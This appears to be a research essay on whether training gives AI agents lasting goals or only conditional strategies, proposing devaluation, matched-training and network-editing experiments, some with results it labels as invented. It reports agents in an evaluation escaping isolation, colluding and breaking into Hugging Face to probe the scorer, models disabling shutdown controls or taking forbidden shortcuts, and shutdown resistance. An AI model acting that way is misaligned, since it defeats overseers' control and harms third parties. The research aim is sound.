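Soares predicted that AI would behave more as though it wanted things once it could complete long tasks, and it can now complete much longer ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons beyond 16 hours.

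These measurements don't settle whether Soares was right, because they record how often a model finishes a task, but not what it does when told to stop or whether it keeps pursuing the same goal in the next task. Chin reports that Palisade's researchers suggested reinforcement learning on maths and code may encourage resistance to shutdown, because it mainly rewards reaching the right answer, even if the model ignores some of the instructions along the way.

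In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's reading, the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

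A conditional strategy could explain the attack, since an agent that wanted only a good score on its current task would have reason to learn about the scorer. But knowledge of the scorer is also a strong candidate for a goal shared across tasks. In RLVR, a program checks the answers on tasks as different as proofs and software, so understanding the checker could help on almost all of them. By Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb, training should be more likely to make a model interested in scoring programs than in money. Christiano similarly told Soares that success in many settings could lead a system to want reward or whatever accompanies it.

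Soares's supporters can point out that the agents treated the test's limits as obstacles and got past them. On the third view, the agents used their skills to pursue a target that the evaluation set. This view explains their persistence better than it explains the break-in, since an agent that reliably took its goals from its developers would presumably have stayed within the test's limits. A shard theorist might say that the agents had learned a motive that scored tests activate, and would expect that motive to be weaker when nobody is scoring their work.

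Role-play is a less convincing explanation here than it is for InstrumentalEval, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. But they did so during a scored evaluation, where an agent that wanted a good score on this one task would behave much like an agent with a lasting interest in how scorers work.

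## Experiments that could separate shared skill from shared goals

The break-in at Hugging Face can't show whether the agents wanted anything beyond a good score on that one test. Many experiments on power-seeking have the same weakness. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how they often measure how readily a model escapes human control or wins by illegitimate means, such as altering the board in chess. These actions help with the assigned task, so a conditional strategy explains them as well as a standing drive does. To separate the two, an experimenter has to make such actions useless for the task and change as little else as possible. The five designs below do this in different ways.

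### Making a useful thing worthless

Psychologists have a test of this kind for animals. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. The aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

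The rats then had the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats, so they must have been acting partly on what pressing would get them and what it was now worth to them. Heavily trained animals often keep working for a devalued reward out of habit, according to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023).

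A developer could run a similar test on the workshop agent. Suppose ropes helped with many jobs in training. The developer tells one copy of the agent that all the ropes in a new yard have rotted, and tells another copy the same about the buckets, which no job ever required. The developer stops updating the parameters, so that the agent can't learn from the test, and counts how many ropes each copy collects. An agent with a conditional strategy won't collect the rotten ropes.

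If the agent keeps collecting ropes after being told about the rot, it may have a habit or a standing drive, or it may not have taken in the message. The rat experiments suggest a message may not be enough. Balleine and Dickinson had earlier found that after one bout of illness, rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar again, though another researcher got the effect without this step. In the 2005 experiments, rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sugar water. Illness reduced the second action immediately, but the first fell only after the rats had tasted the sugar again. Collecting a tool is usually an early step too, so the developer should tell some copies of the agent about the rot and let others handle a rotten rope.

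The developer also needs to check separately that the agent knows that the ropes are useless. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever for devalued food but visited the food tray less often, so they had registered the change. The developer could ask the workshop agent what will happen if it hangs from a rope.

An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that stored forecasts of where actions lead, like the successor features described earlier, can produce the same result if only the reward changes. If crossing ditches stops earning points, an agent with such forecasts can immediately stop collecting ropes. But if the ropes rot, its forecasts are wrong, so it may keep collecting them until it has new experience. Running both versions of the test would show how much the agent relies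 on stored forecasts.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran something close to this test on ten language models. Each of their seven office-style computer tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. In two of the eight versions of each task, the rules allowed the shortcut. The models took it 7.6 percentage points more often when it was useful than when it was useless. The published rates work out to about 17 in 210 runs and 1 in 210, respectively.

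This favours a conditional strategy, as does another comparison, in which the rules forbade the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when that procedure was blocked. But they rarely took it even when it was useful, so the rate had little room to fall. It is also unknown whether these models' training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

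In a smaller study, a model went after a useless object more often. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid that sometimes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. With no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half expected from an agent indifferent to the key.

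When two paths are equally short, taking the one with the key doesn't make the route longer, so a very weak attraction to the key would be enough to decide the choice. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have suggested that the key mattered.

### Training sets that differ in what pays

Both of these studies tested finished models, so neither shows what caused the behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did vary the training by changing the share of mazes with surplus keys. But a maze with many keys and few chests requires a different kind of search from one with few keys and many chests, so the skills changed along with the rewards. A better comparison would keep the required skills the same and change only the rewards.

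Suppose nine in ten workshop jobs need the same toolkit and a material that depends on the job, such as a plank for a fence or a pulley for a high shelf. The other jobs need neither. In the tools-hidden group, the developer gives the agent the material and hides the toolkit. In the tools-supplied group, the developer gives the agent the toolkit and hides the material. Both groups search the same hiding places equally often and get the same practice with tools, but only the tools-hidden group earns points by finding the same thing on job after job.

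The developer also varies the number of jobs, training some agents on 10 and others on 200 with the same total number of attempts, which makes four groups. Before the main test, every agent has to fetch a toolkit and a material on request and use them. If one group does worse, it gets more training until the groups match.

In the main test, the agent has to walk to the flag across open ground. The developer has shown it that tools won't help and has stopped updating its parameters. The toolkit is in a latched cupboard of a kind no group has seen, and taking the detour to it reduces the reward for reaching the flag from 10 points to 9. An agent with only a habit of going to the old hiding places would neither work out the new latch nor give up points for the toolkit. An agent with a standing drive would do both, unless it would lose too many points. Repeating the test with penalties of 3 and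 5 points would show how strong the drive is. Afterwards, the developer asks every agent to open the cupboard, to check that those that walked past could have opened it.

Here are some invented results, showing how often each group fetched the toolkit.

| Training | 10 jobs | 200 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools hidden | 20% | 30% |
| Tools supplied | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row shows how often agents open the cupboard although collecting toolkits never paid in training, perhaps from curiosity or by mistake. The number to analyse is the difference between the two increases:

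(30 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 10 percentage points

This result would support Ngo and colleagues, because training on more jobs made the agents pursue the toolkit more only where finding it had been useful. If both rows had risen by 10 points, training on more jobs would have made the agents more inclined to open cupboards in general. If the top row had fallen towards the bottom one, it would have helped the agents learn to collect tools only when they were useful, as the third view predicts.

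The developer could also test shard theory by placing the tools-hidden group in a yard full of timber and on a bare salt flat. Shard theorists would expect the agents to collect more in the yard. To test Soares's argument, the developer could make the jobs longer and add more obstacles. Soares would expect agents that master these jobs to pursue their goals more stubbornly, but those goals might not include collecting toolkits.

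### How many agents the comparison needs

Suppose the developer wants to compare only the 20% and the 30% in the top row. A study has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of independent trials needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Many studies are smaller than this. For example, Alparslan and colleagues used 76 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for their first OLMo checkpoint runs from 16% to 36%.

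Running one agent 290 times would give a good estimate of what that agent does, but it would say little about the training method. Another agent trained on the same jobs from a different random starting point might behave differently. If the developer runs each agent m times, the total number of runs has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between agents. If agents with the same training typically differ from their group's average by about 14 percentage points, ρ is about 0.1. With 100 runs per agent, each group then needs about 3,200 runs, or 32 separately trained agents. Even with unlimited runs per agent, each group would need 29 agents.

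The difference between the two increases is harder to estimate because it depends on four groups. Estimating it would take about 60 agents per group, or 240 in total. That is feasible in small mazes, where Brown and Young trained 298 agents, but few developers could train 240 large language models from scratch. Developers could instead fine-tune many copies of one model, but the results would apply only to fine-tuning from that model.

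The number of tasks matters too. Two Gemini models took the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed for the choice of tasks and models, the 95% interval for this difference was 3.4 to 28.4 points. The interval was wide despite 1,680 runs, which covered only seven tasks and ten models.

### An agent with nothing to do

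Another experiment removes the job instead of making the tools useless for it. The agent starts with a blank goal in a yard that contains a toolkit and an equally noticeable box of something no job ever needed. The developer measures how much more often the agent goes for the toolkit than for the other box. Ngo and colleagues would expect it to prefer the toolkit, while the third view gives no reason for a preference. Shard theorists would expect this preference to depend on the surroundings. Soares's second claim suggests that a very capable agent would pursue something left over from training, but doesn't specify what.

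An agent that has never seen a blank goal might do the job it was given most often in training. The developer could therefore also test an agent that has just finished a job, which is a more familiar situation. Gwern's point about reserves applies here too, because an idle agent that expects another job has a sensible reason to collect tools. The developer should therefore make clear that the attempt will end in a minute and that the agent can't keep anything.

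A language model has to continue whatever text it is given, so even a blank prompt influences what it does. "You have the computer to yourself for an hour" sounds like the start of a story in which the machine misbehaves. "Wait for the next message" is a better prompt because it gives the model an instruction and no reason to collect anything. If the model then looks for passwords or claims extra storage, it does so without being asked.

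### New tasks that reverse the usefulness of tools

If training has given an agent both skills and a drive, they should affect later learning differently. The developer resumes training the agents on one of three new sets of jobs. Using tools helps in one set, makes no difference in another, and loses points in the third. The developer counts how many attempts an agent needs to reach 90% of the best possible score. These numbers are invented too.

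| Effect of tools in the new jobs | Untrained agents | Tools supplied in old training | Tools hidden in old training |
|---|---|---|---|
| They help | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| They make no difference | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| They lose points | 1,000 | 400 | 900 |

Both trained groups learn faster than untrained agents on all three sets because they already know how to navigate and solve problems. A drive to collect tools would show up in the last row, where the tools-hidden group needs 500 more attempts than the tools-supplied group. Both groups know what tools do, so knowledge of tools can't explain the gap.

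A habit of fetching toolkits could produce the same result as a goal. To rule this out, the developer can move the toolkits to new kinds of hiding place in the third set, where an agent acting from habit would seldom find them and would lose few points. Brown and Young also found that existing preferences can stop new ones from forming, which might slow the agent down even if it ignored the toolkits. The developer would therefore have to check whether the agent was fetching toolkits during the extra attempts.

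Fast learning in the third set wouldn't prove that an agent had no drive for tools. It might have learned a narrow exception, as Ngo and colleagues suggest, and kept the drive everywhere else. Repeating the walk to the flag afterwards would help show whether the drive was gone.

### Changing a goal inside the network

The last design alters the network directly. The developer looks for a pattern of internal activity that predicts whether the agent will seek tools, even after accounting for where the tools are, whether the agent has any and whether they would help. The developer then weakens that pattern in one copy of the agent and, as a control, weakens an unrelated pattern by the same amount in another copy.

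The developer repeats the walk to the flag to see whether the agent still makes the detour. The developer also tests separately whether the agent can still fetch a toolkit when asked, predict what an axe will do, and finish a long job with the tools supplied. If the detours stop and the skills remain, the drive was separable from the skills. This is the clearest test of the view that the two cannot be separated, because if that view is right, an agent that stops making detours will also get worse at long jobs.

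Such edits are difficult in practice. As with Mini and colleagues' maze network, an edit may change what the agent perceives rather than its goal. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, researchers copied internal activity from runs with the agent or goal in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the action. Their edits concerned location, so they don't show whether a model's attraction to a useless key could be removed.

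If editing the network failed to change an agent's pursuit of tools, that would be weak evidence, because the network may represent the same goal in several places. A successful edit would be more informative if it worked in yards and jobs that the developer hadn't used to find the pattern.

### What the four views predict

The table simplifies each view. The last column follows shard theory because Thorstad and Gallow criticise arguments about what agents will do but don't offer a theory of how training shapes agents.

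| Design | Shared training instils shared goals | Skill and drive are inseparable | Skill serves any goal | Useful means do not become general aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a resource worthless | Keeps collecting it, even by new routes | Keeps pursuing something, not necessarily this | Stops once it knows | Continues only in familiar surroundings |
| Matched training sets | Collects most after many jobs that rewarded finding tools | Persistence grows with the difficulty of the jobs | Collects no more than the control group | Collects more only in familiar surroundings |
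| No goal | Collects tools | Pursues something left over from training | Shows no steady preference | Depends on the surroundings |
| New tasks | Learns slowly when tools do harm | Learns to get past obstacles quickly but drops old aims slowly | Learns quickly in all three sets | Learns slowly only where the old cues are present |
| Changing the network | Collecting falls and skill remains | Skill at long jobs falls too | Changing the current goal redirects the same skills | Each edit affects some surroundings and not others |

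Some of these predictions are easier to refute than others. If agents trained on 200 jobs with hidden tools kept walking past the cupboard, even when the detour was tiny, Ngo and colleagues' claim about resources would be hard to defend, at least for agents of that kind. Soares could accept almost any result about toolkits, because he doesn't say what an agent will want. The experiments with longer jobs and internal edits matter more for his view. Shard theorists would have to say in advance which surroundings count as familiar, or they could explain any pattern afterwards.

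### Other reasons for the same behaviour

An agent may collect something because it has misunderstood the task. For example, an agent that seems to detour towards a key could be trying to reach the goal but be wrong about where it is. Mistaken beliefs can be common. The GPT-OSS-20B study used a classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct in the reconstructed one, though some of these matches must be luck.

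Models can also misjudge which instruction matters most. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's shutdown test and concluded that the model resisted shutdown because it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, resistance depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

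Clarifying a prompt to rule out confusion may introduce another explanation for a model's behavior. "Allow shutdown even if the task is unfinished" corrects a misunderstanding, but it is also a stronger order, which a model with a weak drive to resist shutdown might obey. *Why did my model do that* calls comparing behavior under different prompts its most effective way of checking an explanation, but warns that it is hard to know what a changed prompt has changed, and recommends combining several methods. *Model Incrimination* proposes listing the possible causes of a worrying action, including confusion, before testing them.

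The setting may suggest that the agent should collect things. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns about conflicting instructions and environmental nudges, which can produce behaviour that looks like a motive. A message that the ropes are rotten also draws attention to ropes. The control message about buckets shows whether a warning about rot changes the agent's behaviour in general, but measuring the effect of mentioning ropes would require a second control message saying that the ropes are in good condition.

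An experimenter can invent two resources with meaningless names and choose at random which one will be useful in training. If the language model later seeks the resource that used to be useful and ignores the other, the likely cause is its training on the tasks. Imitation of human text is a less likely explanation because the model won't have read about either resource.

Awareness of being tested is harder to deal with. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 of 1,680 runs in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, and in ten of these it didn't take the shortcut. But a model could suspect a test without mentioning it, and if it then behaved well, the experiment would miss a real drive. Small agents trained from scratch in mazes avoid both this problem and imitation, but they lack the broad knowledge that might let a more capable model recognise when a resource is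 useless.
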